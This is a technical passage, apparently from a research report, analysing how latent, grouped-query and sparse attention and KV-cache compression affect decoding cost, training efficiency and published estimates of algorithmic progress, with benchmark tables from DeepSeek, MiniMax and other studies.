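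Converting a trained model to latent attention is harder than averaging heads. When Meng and Pan converted Llama 3 8B, a grouped-query model, to their variant of latent attention, its average on eight tests fell from 69.0% to 56.9%. Training on another 30 billion tokens and a short fine-tuning run brought the average back to 69.0%, but the score on MMLU, an exam in many school and university subjects, stayed about 4.5 points below the original model's.

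### The three designs on one model

The model from the background section has 80 layers and 64 heads of dimension 128, and stores two bytes per number. For the sharing designs, the size formula needs only a different number of key-value heads. With eight groups, for example, the cache takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token. Latent attention needs a slightly different formula, because one vector stands in for both key and value:

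layers × (latent length + rotary key length) × bytes per number

With DeepSeek's lengths, this gives 80 × (512 + 64) × 2 = 92,160 bytes. The times below are for one new token after 10,000 tokens of context, at a TPU v4's peak speeds and under the same simplifying assumptions as before.

| Design | Cache per token | Cache for 10,000 tokens | Time to read it | Arithmetic on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
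| Full attention | 2,621 KB | 26.2 GB | 22 ms | 0.1 ms |
| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 328 KB | 3.3 GB | 2.7 ms | 0.1 ms |
| Latent | 92 KB | 0.9 GB | 0.8 ms | 0.4 ms |
| Multi-query | 41 KB | 0.4 GB | 0.3 ms | 0.1 ms |

With latent or multi-query attention, reading the cache takes roughly as long as all the arithmetic, including the half-millisecond for the rest of the model. The size of the latent cache doesn't depend on the number of heads, so the saving is 28-fold in this model and 57-fold in DeepSeek-V3, which has twice as many heads.

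### Which design decodes fastest depends on the hardware

According to this table, latent attention should easily beat grouped-query attention, but the table assumes one kind of chip and ignores the effect of splitting a model across several chips. Meng and Pan tested both factors. They built a variant of latent attention whose heads share expanded keys and values in groups, so the same model can run from either the compact latent cache or an ordinary grouped-query cache with eight groups. They timed both caches on two NVIDIA chips. The H800 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. The H20-3e has faster memory but much slower arithmetic, so it can do only about 31.

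| Thousands of queries per second per GPU | Latent cache | Eight-group cache |
|---|---|---|
| H800, one GPU | 261 | 75 |
| H800, model split over eight | 313 | 558 |
| H20-3e, one GPU | 47 | 101 |
| H20-3e, model split over eight | 95 | 742 |

On a single H800, the latent cache is 3.5 times as fast as the grouped-query cache. On a single H20-3e, it is less than half as fast, because absorption needs more arithmetic than that chip can supply. Splitting the model across eight GPUs also changes the result on the H800. Each GPU then needs only one group's keys and values from the grouped-query cache, 640 bytes per token in each layer, but it needs the entire latent vector and its rotary key from the latent cache, 1,152 bytes. The tests covered only the attention kernel, with the split simulated on one GPU. The two caches also ran on kernels from different developers, which probably explains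 part of the gaps.

The difference is much smaller in a complete system. Meng and Pan converted DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, and served it on eight H20-3e chips. The grouped cache raised output by 22–35% with the same number of users, although the kernel was 7.8 times as fast. The cache did not speed up the rest of the model, the communication between chips or the prefill of each prompt. A kernel speedup can therefore greatly overstate how many more copies of a model the same chips could run.

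Other researchers have kept the latent vector but split it into pieces that separate GPUs can load. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) reports that a version with several latent vectors decodes up to twice as fast as DeepSeek's kernel. Liu and colleagues split the latent vector four ways and measured a 2.8-fold speedup over latent attention at contexts of 128,000 to 2 million tokens.

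### Whether latent attention also makes training more efficient

In the comparisons DeepSeek published with DeepSeek-V2, grouped-query attention did worse than full attention, while latent attention did about as well and sometimes better. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) states without qualification that latent attention achieves better performance. The DeepSeek-V3 report more cautiously calls its performance "comparable" to full attention and includes no new test of it. The difference matters because a design that gives a better model for the same training compute is by definition a gain in training efficiency, whatever it was built for.

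Benchmark scores are a weak test of whether a model stays as good after its KV cache is changed. When Meng and Pan converted DeepSeek-V3.1, its average accuracy on eight tests hardly moved, from 77.84% to 77.79%, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 3.21 to 6.05. Two models can therefore score about the same on multiple-choice questions but differ greatly in how well they predict text, which is what most measures of training efficiency use.

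Liu and colleagues ran a better test. They trained a model with each design from scratch on 98.3 billion tokens of educational web text, adjusting the width of the feed-forward layers so that every model had about 2.9 billion parameters. The grouped-query model had six key-value heads for 24 query heads. They were arguing for a rival design and used latent attention as a baseline, so they had little reason to favor it.

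| Design | Feed-forward width | Perplexity, average of seven text collections | Perplexity, held-out text from the training source | Average accuracy on seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 8,192 | 13.860 | 9.434 | 57.81% |
| Multi-query | 10,152 | 14.306 | 9.533 | 57.55% |
| Grouped-query | 9,728 | 14.139 | 9.427 | 57.89% |
| Latent | 9,448 | 13.727 | 9.284 | 58.75% |

Multi-query attention raised average perplexity by 3.2%, about two to three times the penalty that Shazeer found. Grouped-query attention recovered only 37% of that loss on average, but all of it on text like the training data. When some of the weights started from different random values, it recovered 63% of the average loss. So grouping wins back most of the quality, as is usually claimed, in some tests but not in others. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes writes that grouped-query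 and latent attention together "clawed back most" of what multi-query attention had lost. By these figures, latent attention recovered slightly more than the full loss.

Its perplexity was lower than full attention's on six of the seven collections, and 1% lower on average. Liu and colleagues had corrected the scale of the latent vectors, which DeepSeek's original design did not do. Without that correction, average perplexity was 0.6% lower than full attention's. Wider feed-forward layers can't fully explain the improvement, since the multi-query and grouped-query models had even wider ones and did worse.

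The lead is small compared with the effect of other choices. Changing only the starting weights changed the perplexity of the full-attention model by 1.7%. Adding a gate to the output of attention, which does not affect the cache, improved the grouped-query model by 2.4% and made it slightly better than full attention without a gate.

A rough calculation converts the lead into training compute. On held-out text from the training source, the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) was 2.24 with full attention and 0.016 lower with latent attention. Meng and Pan fitted a curve to their latent-attention models in which the part of the loss that more compute can remove is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.123. If more compute could eventually remove 1.0 of full attention's loss, full attention would need about 14% more compute to match latent attention. It would need about 6% more if all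 of the loss is removable and 30% more if only 0.5 is.

Latent attention also takes slightly more compute per token to train. The rotary part makes each key longer, which adds about a quarter to the arithmetic of scoring keys and mixing values. At this experiment's 2,048-token context, this is one to three percent of all training arithmetic, and the share grows with context length. The net gain in training efficiency at this scale is therefore probably real but modest, perhaps 5–25%. Latent attention also shrinks the cache 28-fold or more, so a forecaster who measured only training loss would miss nearly all of its value.

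Comparing whole training runs can't show how much of the savings came from attention. Sanderson and colleagues compare the 2.8 million GPU-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 with the 30.8 million used for Llama 3.1 405B, and name latent attention as one of several causes of the difference. But DeepSeek-V3 also used low-precision arithmetic and a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Either could affect training compute far more than a 1% difference in perplexity would.

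The evidence from larger models is indirect. Meng and Pan trained latent attention and their grouped variant of it at six sizes, and the loss gap between the two narrowed from 0.018 for the smallest models to 0.004 for the largest. They did not train a model with full attention, so their results don't show whether latent attention's lead over it also narrows with scale.

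## Storing and consulting fewer tokens: sparse attention and KV-cache compression

Grouped-query and latent attention make each token's entry in the KV cache smaller, but the cache still holds an entry for every token, and the chip still reads them all at every decoding step. Sparse attention reduces this reading because each new token attends to only some earlier tokens, rather than all of them as in dense attention. Other methods reduce storage by merging or deleting old tokens' entries, or by storing them at lower precision.

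A developer can build such a method into a model during training, or an operator can add it to a finished model. Adding it later doesn't change the compute used for training, but training with sparse attention can reduce it if the training texts are long.

### Choosing which tokens to consult

Sparse attention has to find the useful old tokens without doing the full work of attention on all of them. DeepSeek published one design, Native Sparse Attention, in early 2025, and used another in its V3.2 model that December. V3.2 has an indexer, a second and much cheaper scoring step that runs first. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the successor model, gives the scoring rule that V4 took over:

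score = Σ_h w_h · ReLU(q_h · k)

Here k is a short indexer key that the model stored for the old token. The model computes several short queries q_h and the weights w_h from the new token. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. V3.2 keeps the 2,048 old tokens with the highest scores and runs ordinary attention only on those.

At a context of a million tokens, attention then handles about 500 times fewer tokens. But the indexer still scores every old token, and the model must keep every cache entry because a token that is useless now may be useful later. The developers of vLLM, open-source software for serving models, estimate that V3.2 needs 83.9 GiB for a million-token text at two bytes per number, 22% more than it would without sparse attention. Each of the 61 layers stores 1,152 bytes per token for latent attention and 256 bytes for the indexer key.

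Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, describe a design from MiniMax, another Chinese developer. It selects blocks of 128 neighbouring tokens, because GPUs handle long runs of numbers more efficiently than scattered ones. An index branch scores each old token, and a block's score is the highest score of any token in it. Each group of query heads then consults 16 blocks, one of which is always the block that contains the current token. So each query consults at most 2,048 tokens, however long the text is. For a text of N tokens, the operation counts are

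dense: 2 · H_q · d_h · N²

sparse: H_kv · d_idx · N² + 4 · H_q · d_h · N · 2,048

where H_q is the number of query heads, d_h their length, H_kv the number of groups and d_idx the length of the index vectors. The first sparse term is the cost of selection, and it still grows with N². Lai and colleagues report 28.4 times fewer attention operations at a million tokens, which implies that selection costs 1/32 as much as dense attention. Selection therefore accounts for almost 90% of the remaining operations, and the saving can never exceed 32-fold at any length.

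The measured speedups on an H800 were smaller, at 14.2-fold for prefill and 7.6-fold for decoding. *Latent Sparse Attention* (2026) presents a method meant to reduce the compute needed for selection. At ten million tokens, it decodes one attention layer up to 4.6 times as fast as the block-sparse attention of GLM-5.3-Flash, another Chinese model. The method also has a tree-shaped search whose compute should grow more slowly than N², but the paper extrapolates that this would outperform a plain scan in prefill only beyond ten million tokens.

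The ordinary training signal can't improve the selector's scores, because each token is either selected or left out, and a small change in its score usually doesn't affect the model's prediction. Lai and colleagues therefore add a separate loss that trains the index branch to match the main attention, by comparing its weights on the selected tokens with the average weights from the real query heads. The model runs dense attention for the first few iterations while the selector learns, so that the selector doesn't start by choosing blocks at random.

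### DeepSeek-V4: merge, then select

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and activates 49 billion per token, and V4-Flash has 284 billion and activates 13 billion. Unlike V3.2, V4 shrinks the KV cache by merging neighbouring tokens. After the first two layers, its layers alternate between merging 4 tokens and 128 tokens into each cache entry.

A four-token layer works as follows:

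1. The model computes a vector of 512 numbers for each token, along with 512 merging weights.
2. After every fourth token, it merges the latest eight tokens into one entry. For each of the 512 numbers, a softmax over the eight tokens decides how much each contributes, so an entry can take some of its numbers mostly from one token and some from another. Successive groups of eight overlap by four, which leaves one entry for every four tokens.
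3. An indexer scores the merged entries and selects the best 1,024 in V4-Pro or 512 in V4-Flash.
4. The model adds the latest 128 tokens, unmerged. A token cannot use the merged entry of its own group, which would contain information from later tokens, so without this window it would have no access to its nearest neighbours.
5. Attention runs on the selected entries and the window. All heads share the same entries, as in multi-query attention, and each entry serves as both key and value.

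Using one vector as both key and value halves the storage. But RoPE normally rotates keys according to their position and leaves values alone. With a shared vector, the values are rotated too, so the output of attention depends on absolute positions as well as distances. V4 corrects this by rotating the output back.

A 128-token layer skips the selection. A million tokens become about 8,000 entries, few enough for every query to consult all of them.

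The vLLM developers' estimate of V4-Pro's cache follows from these sizes. At two bytes per number, an entry takes 1,024 bytes, and in the four-token layers its indexer key takes another 256 bytes.

| | Bytes per token and layer | Layers | Bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | 1,408 | 61 | 85,888 |
| V4-Pro, four-token layers | 1,280 / 4 = 320 | 30 | 9,600 |
| V4-Pro, 128-token layers | 1,024 / 128 = 8 | 31 | 248 |

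V4-Pro's cache takes 9,848 bytes per token, almost all of it in the four-token layers. This is 11% of V3.2's total, close to the 10% DeepSeek reports. In practice, V4 stores most of these numbers in one byte each and the indexer keys in half a byte each, which reduces the total to about 4,900 bytes. By the formula from the background section, a grouped-query model with eight groups and the same number of layers would need about 250,000 bytes. This agrees with DeepSeek's statement that V4's cache is about 2% as large as a typical grouped-query model's.

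DeepSeek also estimates that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per generated token as V3.2, although it activates a third more parameters. V4-Flash needs 10% as many operations and 7% as much cache as V3.2, partly because it is a smaller model. DeepSeek weights these operation counts by precision, so an operation on four-bit numbers can count for less than one on eight-bit numbers. Some of the saving may therefore come from lower precision, which speeds up a chip only if its circuits support it.

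### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: sharing the cache between layers

In September 2026 DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters plus a separate lookup memory. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a long-context cache of 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's.

Part of the reduction comes from sharing entries between layers. The first two of the 40 layers use only a window of recent tokens. Of the other 38, four store their own entries and 34 reuse those of an earlier layer. Thirty of those 34 also reuse an earlier layer's selection of entries, while the other four make their own selection from the shared entries. Every layer still computes its own queries and keeps its own 128-token window.

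V4.1-Flash also stores the entries in four bits per number, with a one-byte scale for every 16 numbers, so an entry of 512 numbers takes 256 + 32 = 288 bytes. The entry's indexer key, in a standard four-bit format with one scale for every 32 numbers, takes 68 bytes. Three of the four storing layers merge tokens in pairs, so each needs (288 + 68) / 2 = 178 bytes per token. The fourth doesn't merge tokens and needs 356, which brings the total to 3 × 178 + 356 = 890 bytes per token, or less than 1 GB for a million-token text. V4-Flash stores about five entries per token across all its layers, and V4.1-Flash stores two and a half, so sharing halves the cache and lower precision nearly halves it again.

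Another change reduced the computation needed for prefill. The lower 20 layers act as an encoder and the upper 20 as a decoder, and the upper layers compute their stored entries from the output of layer 20. During prefill, all but the last 128 prompt tokens can therefore stop after layer 20. Those 128 continue through the upper layers to fill the attention windows there. The model activates 8 billion parameters per token in prefill and 16 billion in decoding.

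During decoding, the first decoder layer scans the whole context and picks up to 16,384 candidates, and later layers search only among those. DeepSeek estimates that increasing the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the number of operations per generated token by only a quarter.

Services also keep caches on disk between a user's messages to avoid processing the same text again. Windows of recent tokens took up nearly half of V4's disk cache. V4.1-Flash leaves them out and rebuilds them when needed by processing the last 128 tokens again. The result is approximate, because an exact rebuild would take 128 tokens for every layer. DeepSeek found almost no loss in quality, but warns that this shortcut and errors in selection may cause failures in conditions it did not test.

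### Changing the cache of a finished model

DeepSeek began storing the cache in four bits after pre-training, the long first stage of training, when the model was already capable. Four bits can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each positive or negative, and each group of 16 numbers shares a scale that adjusts this range to fit them. If the largest number in a group is 9, a scale of 1.5 fits, and 5.1 is rounded to 4.5 and 0.2 to 0. DeepSeek simulated this rounding during the rest of training so that the model could adapt to it, but kept the windows of recent tokens in eight bits because they proved more sensitive. It describes the loss in performance as marginal but gives no scores with and without the rounding.

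Deleting tokens can save more memory, but the model can't get them back. The simplest rule is to keep only a window of recent tokens. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) compares window sizes on AIME 2025, a set of American math competition problems on which models write long chains of reasoning. The last column below shows speed divided by answer length, relative to keeping all tokens.

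| Window (tokens) | Score | Tokens per answer | Tokens per second at 32,000 tokens | Answers per second, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 27.7% | 47,643 | 8,973 | 2.4× |
| 4,096 | 33.9% | 29,943 | 5,479 | 2.4× |
| 8,192 | 35.8% | 19,373 | 3,291 | 2.2× |
| 16,384 | 35.3% | 19,872 | 2,441 | 1.6× |
| Everything | 34.2% | 19,158 | 1,477 | 1× |

With the smallest window, the model generates tokens six times as fast but writes answers two and a half times as long, and gets fewer of them right. A window four times larger produces answers at almost the same speed and loses no accuracy. Tokens per second, the usual measure of cache speedups, can therefore greatly overstate the gain.

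More careful methods choose which tokens to delete or skip. Hwang (2026), in *LOCKS*, compared several of them on AIME 2026 using Qwen3-4B, a small open model. With a budget of 2,048 tokens per step, the best of four earlier methods scored more than 14 points below the full cache. On an easier set of mathematics problems, the earlier methods had mostly caught up with the full cache at that budget. Some of the four delete tokens permanently, but choosing the wrong tokens to consult can be as harmful as deleting them. Hwang points out that Quest, one of the four, deletes nothing and still scored 0% on AIME with a budget of 512 tokens.

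Hwang's own method keeps the whole cache and adds a short summary of the keys in each page of 16 tokens. At each step, it uses the summaries to estimate how much attention each page would receive, then reads only the pages with the highest estimates. It matched the full cache on AIME while reading 512 tokens. The summaries add 4–10% to the cache, so the method reduces reading but not storage. It made a complete decoding step 1.8 times as fast at 512,000 tokens. The gain rose to about fourfold when Hwang moved the full cache to the host computer's larger but slower memory, because the GPU could then serve 58 users at once, with 64,000 tokens each, instead of 12.

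This kind of selection can also speed up prefill. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) applies it to two already trained Qwen3.5 models and reports prefill 2.9–3.0 times as fast and decoding 2.3–2.9 times as fast at a million tokens. It also reports that the sparse 4-billion-parameter model scored higher on a long-context test than the dense 2-billion-parameter one, with about the same prefill time at 512,000 tokens. An operator who wants speed could switch to a smaller model, so a method is worth using only if it beats that alternative.

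V4 merges entries using weights it learned in training, so an operator can't add this form of merging to a model that never learned them.

### Quality on long texts

Evidence that the DeepSeek designs preserve quality is weak, because DeepSeek published no version of V4 that differed only in its attention. On LongBench-V2, a test of reasoning over long documents, the pre-trained V3.2 scored 40.2%, V4-Flash 44.7% and V4-Pro 51.5%. But V4 had new training data, a new optimiser and other design changes, any of which could have raised the score or hidden a loss from the new attention. V4.1-Flash scored 45.2%, only half a point above V4-Flash, although it gained 5.8 points on a test of knowledge and 9.9 on one of coding. V4.1-Flash's stronger compression could have slightly hurt its performance on long texts, but the pattern could have many other causes.

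DeepSeek also ran the long-context tests of the finished models itself. On MRCR, which tests whether a model can retrieve a particular item from a long text, V4-Pro scored 83.5, compared with 92.9 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 76.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 83.5 is probably an average that includes shorter texts. Hugging Face, which hosts the model files, reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that on the version with eight similar items, DeepSeek's own chart shows accuracy staying above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens and falling to 0.59 at a million. V4-Pro therefore accepts a million tokens but uses them less reliably than 256,000.

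### MiniMax's return to dense attention

MiniMax published better-controlled evidence, after changing its mind twice. Its Text-01 and M1 models, from 2025, combined some dense layers with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) gives the rule by which this replaces the cache:

S_t = γ · S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

S is a fixed-size table to which the model adds the product of each new token's value and key. The model multiplies S by a query to get its output. Neither the memory nor the work per token grows with the length of the text. But the factor γ, which is below 1, shrinks the contribution of older tokens, and the model can't look up any single token exactly because all of them are added together in S.

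In October 2025 MiniMax released M2, in which every layer consults all earlier tokens. MiniMax calls this full attention, though M2 shares keys and values in groups. *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, by Sun, the head of M2's pre-training, gives the reasons. The combined design had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests, but at larger scale it was worse at reasoning that takes several steps. The team built a substitute test for that weakness and improved the design until it passed, but could not tell whether the test would predict real performance in a still larger model. Harder tasks also need far more computation to detect a difference. Linear attention was more sensitive to low precision, and its software was less mature and lacked good support for reusing caches between messages.

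MiniMax had also tried limiting some of M2's attention to a sliding window. It continued the pre-training of several such variants for up to trillions of tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports the results, the first five rows after pre-training and the last three after fine-tuning:

| Test | Dense | Partly sliding window |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
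| Common words in a text of 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
| Common words in a text of 128,000 tokens | 90 | 72 |
| Translation learned from material in the prompt | 60 | 45 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Web research (XBench) | 58.0 | 63.0 |
| Telephone support (τ²-Bench telecom) | 32.5 | 21.0 |

The loss from the window showed up mainly on texts longer than 32,000 tokens, so a developer who looked only at the first three rows would have missed it.

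Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, reached the opposite conclusion. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) finds that models that mix sliding-window and dense layers match or beat fully dense ones if each head has a learned attention sink. Softmax weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful in its window still has to put its weight somewhere, and the sink absorbs it. Sun had ruled out sinks as the explanation for MiniMax's failure. One difference is that MiniMax converted models that had already learned, early in pre-training, to look up distant tokens, and Sun thinks later training can hardly change that behavior. MiniMax also tried adding special sink tokens, while Xiaomi used a learned term in the softmax. Both results may therefore be right for the models each company trained.

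By June 2026 MiniMax had again replaced dense attention, using its block-selecting sparse attention in a new model, M3. Unlike a sliding window, this design keeps every token available and selects which blocks each query attends to. Lai and colleagues trained a 109-billion-parameter model from scratch on 3 trillion tokens and found that it performed on par with a dense grouped-query model. This is a much better test than comparing two generations of a product. But MiniMax's earlier design had also matched dense attention on benchmarks before its weakness appeared at larger scale, so parity at one size is only moderate evidence of parity at larger ones.

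### Which of these savings also reach training

Sun describes efficient attention as a way to save computation, and thinks a developer who wanted the same quality from fewer training tokens would pursue other methods. Sparse attention can still reduce the computation per training token, and the saving depends on the length of the training texts. The table below shows billions of operations per token in the forward pass, calculated by applying MiniMax's formulas to the 80-layer, 70-billion-parameter example from the background section and assuming that selection again takes 1/32 as much computation as dense attention.

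| Length of training text | Rest of the model | Dense attention | Sparse attention | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 140 | 5 | 6 | none |
| 65,536 tokens | 140 | 86 | 8 | 1.5× |
| 1,048,576 tokens | 140 | 1,374 | 48 | 8× |

Sparse attention saves nothing when a developer trains on short texts, but it saves most of the cost of training on million-token texts. Real training runs mix lengths. DeepSeek began training V4 with dense attention on texts of 4,000 tokens, and introduced sparse attention when it lengthened them to 64,000. It trained V4.1-Flash with sparse attention from the start on texts of 64,000 tokens, and used million-token texts only for the last 11 trillion of 45 trillion tokens. The eightfold saving is also partly hypothetical, because a developer without sparse attention would probably not have trained on such long texts.

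Merging tokens reduces training arithmetic too, since each query has fewer entries to consult. The split into encoder and decoder does not, because the model makes a prediction at every position during training, so every token must pass through all 40 layers. Storing the cache in fewer bits or deleting parts of it doesn't reduce pre-training compute either, because pre-training doesn't use a KV cache. Some methods speed up only one phase of inference. *SAS* (2026) reports a roughly 13-fold speedup in decoding for Qwen3-4B with eight users, and none in prefill.

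Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, is an exception because the model learns from the scores of many long answers, which it generates by ordinary decoding with a KV cache. DeepSeek generates these answers with the same low-precision parameters and fast decoding software that it uses to serve customers. Any method that makes decoding cheaper can therefore lower the cost of this stage, even if it does nothing for pre-training.

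## Three measures of algorithmic progress and how attention innovations score on them

Three published estimates of algorithmic progress in language models are similar, but they don't all measure the same thing. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has guessed a factor of about 4 a year, and Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated about 3. Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that Ho and Amodei were estimating the cost of training a model, and Gundlach the cost of running one, so Gundlach's figure doesn't confirm the other two. The difference matters especially for attention, because the same method can look like a large advance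 on one measure and no advance on another.

### What each measure holds fixed

Training efficiency measures how few arithmetic operations anyone currently needs to train a model to a fixed loss on a chosen test text. If that minimum has halved since last year, training efficiency has doubled. A single invention's contribution to training efficiency is its compute-equivalent gain, a term that Davidson and three co-authors introduced in 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) define it as a function f(C) such that training with the new method on C/f(C) operations gives the same performance as training with the old one on C operations. A gain of 2 means that the new method needs half the compute. They use a function instead of a single number because a method can provide a larger gain in a large training run than in a small one.

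Inference efficiency is measured at a fixed benchmark score. For a score S, P(S) is the lowest hardware cost of running the whole benchmark on any model that reaches S. This cost covers every token the model writes, so a model with cheap tokens and very long answers may still be expensive to run. Hardware costs are usually secret, so researchers use the prices companies charge instead.

Cognitive output is the amount of useful thinking that a fixed set of hardware can do per hour. This is close to what a takeoff model needs, but it has no agreed unit. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues describe something similar in an earlier post, where they write that progress in inference determines how many "virtual workers" can operate in parallel.

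Inference efficiency and cognitive output can grow by different amounts. Suppose a server generates 1,000 tokens per second, a research task takes 100,000 tokens, and half of all attempts succeed. The server then makes 36 attempts an hour and completes 18 tasks. If a smaller KV cache triples its speed, it completes 54 tasks an hour at a third of the cost per task. The operator could instead let the model think three times as long on each attempt. The server would still make 36 attempts an hour, and if 80% of them succeeded, it would complete about 29 tasks. Some of those tasks may be problems that no short attempt could solve, and they may be worth far more. A measure of cost at a fixed score does not count the gain from reaching a higher score than was possible before.

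### The eight-month halving time

Ho and colleagues collected results for about 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, and could use 231 of them. Each model had a reported perplexity on one of three standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trained on:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants they fitted to the data. They then let each of the two terms shrink by a constant percentage per year, as if later models had more parameters and training tokens than they actually had. Training compute is about 6·N·D operations, so the growth in this "effective" N and D gives the growth in effective compute.

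By the coefficients of the paper's preferred equation, a year of progress was equivalent to about three and a half times as much training text and almost no extra parameters. That equation gives a median halving time of 6.1 months. Pooling all the equations tested gives 7.5 months, which the paper reports as about 8. These estimates are very uncertain. The abstract of the conference version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, equivalent to a 64-fold to 1.5-fold gain per year, while another version gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. A direct check comparing the compute of successive models with similar perplexity gave halving times of 12 and 17 months.

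Estimating training compute as 6·N·D largely determines how attention methods score, whatever the data show. The formula has no term for memory traffic or idle chips, so FlashAttention's gain is exactly 1. It also omits the attention operations that grow with text length, so the operations that sparse attention skips don't count as savings. Multi-query and latent attention can affect their scores only by changing the loss.

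More efficient attention can also raise measured progress indirectly by allowing longer contexts, which help a model predict the next token. Ho and colleagues did not control for context length. Their rough calculation suggests that longer contexts reduced the loss each year by 10–60% as much as algorithmic progress did. They link longer contexts to FlashAttention, among other methods. So some of the measured trend may come from more efficient attention, but their data are not enough to isolate its contribution.

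### Tracing the gain to two inventions

The eight-month trend, extended from 2014 to 2023, implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues caution that no comparison in their data shows a gain even half that large. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find which inventions could have produced it by training small language models and varying one component at a time, such as the optimiser (the rule that updates the parameters) or the way the model encodes positions. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. The full set gave 7.9 times the efficiency of an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and was the dominant design for language models before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so multiplying published gains overstates progress.

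The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the training run, from 7.9-fold for an easy loss target to 29-fold for a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this pattern to the training runs of 2023, at about 1.3 × 10²² operations. They also calculated the benefit of a 2022 correction by researchers at DeepMind, who showed that developers should increase training text and parameters in equal proportion instead of favouring parameters.

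| Change | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× |
| Better balance of text and parameters | 3.7× |
| Everything else in the study | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The transformer and the better balance make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. If this is right, much of the eight-month trend came from the same two ideas yielding larger gains as training runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a company that never changes its mixture-of-experts design but keeps training bigger models. Its algorithms appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but the gain over ordinary transformers stays at twofold, so the rate of improvement on that comparison is zero.

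Anson Ho reassessed the original estimate in a 2026 newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. Ho takes the new argument seriously but doesn't consider it conclusive, because the experiments were tiny and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Ho thinks better training data also explains much of the progress, and guesses that software as a whole now improves training efficiency about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. Ho also reports Parker Whitfill's objection that the original equation assumes every lab has equally good methods at any given date, and that correcting for this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

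Both studies stop in 2023 and have little on recent attention methods. Neither covers latent attention or the later work on long contexts. One of Gundlach's co-authors, replying to Byrnes online, said these were important contributors but outside the paper's scope. The paper describes FlashAttention as an advance that saves time and energy without changing operation counts. The 2.6-fold gain for "everything else" therefore can't be used to estimate the gain from faster attention.

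### Testing attention methods one at a time

Sanderson and colleagues directly measured compute-equivalent gains for several attention methods. Using nanoGPT, a short public program for training models like GPT-2, they trained models at two sizes, compact (about 50 million parameters) and full (about 110 million). Each run lasted 50,000 steps on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The target was the unmodified model's final loss, and they counted the steps each variant needed to reach it. A variant that reached it in 25,000 steps would have a gain of 2. If a variant never reached the target, they took its best loss and divided the number of steps the unmodified model needed to match that loss by the number the variant had taken.

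| Change to the model | Gain, compact | Gain, full | Lowest loss, compact | Lowest loss, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.799 | 3.542 |
| FlashAttention | 1.063 | 1.000 | 3.794 | 3.532 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.673 | 0.931 | 3.846 | 3.535 |
| Sparse attention | 0.515 | 0.964 | 3.886 | 3.418 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.836 | 1.421 | 3.725 | 3.498 |
| RoPE | 1.870 | 1.350 | 3.725 | 3.398 |
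| Layer normalisation, RoPE and FlashAttention | 3.483 | 1.800 | 3.656 | 3.287 |

Layer normalisation rescales the numbers inside the network to keep training stable. Like RoPE, the position encoding described earlier, it improves what the model learns from a given amount of text, and both score well above 1.

FlashAttention does the same calculation as ordinary attention, so its true gain is 1. The compact model's score of 1.063 therefore gives an idea of the noise, because a 0.005 difference in loss between two runs that should have been equivalent moved the score by 6%. FlashAttention did cut training time, from 106 to 83 minutes for the compact model (22%) and from 484 to 320 minutes for the full one (34%).

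Multi-query attention was clearly worse than ordinary attention in the compact model and only slightly worse in the full one. Sanderson and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is "compute-dependent", meaning that it helps mainly at large scale. But two sizes are not enough to establish a trend. Each run also covered only a twelfth of the about 600,000 steps the full model needs to converge, and a method that learns slowly at first may catch up later. The models were also thousands of times smaller than the largest ones now in use.

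The table also contains an error, or the method differs from its description. In the full model, multi-query and sparse attention both reached a lower loss than the unmodified model, yet both have gains below 1. Under the paper's procedure, both gains should be at least 1, because a variant that gets below the unmodified model's lowest loss must have reached that model's final loss in at most 50,000 steps. Sparse attention's loss was close to that of RoPE, which scored 1.35. FlashAttention and multi-query attention had almost identical losses but scored 1.000 and 0.931. It would be unwise to rely on the full-model scores for multi-query and sparse attention.

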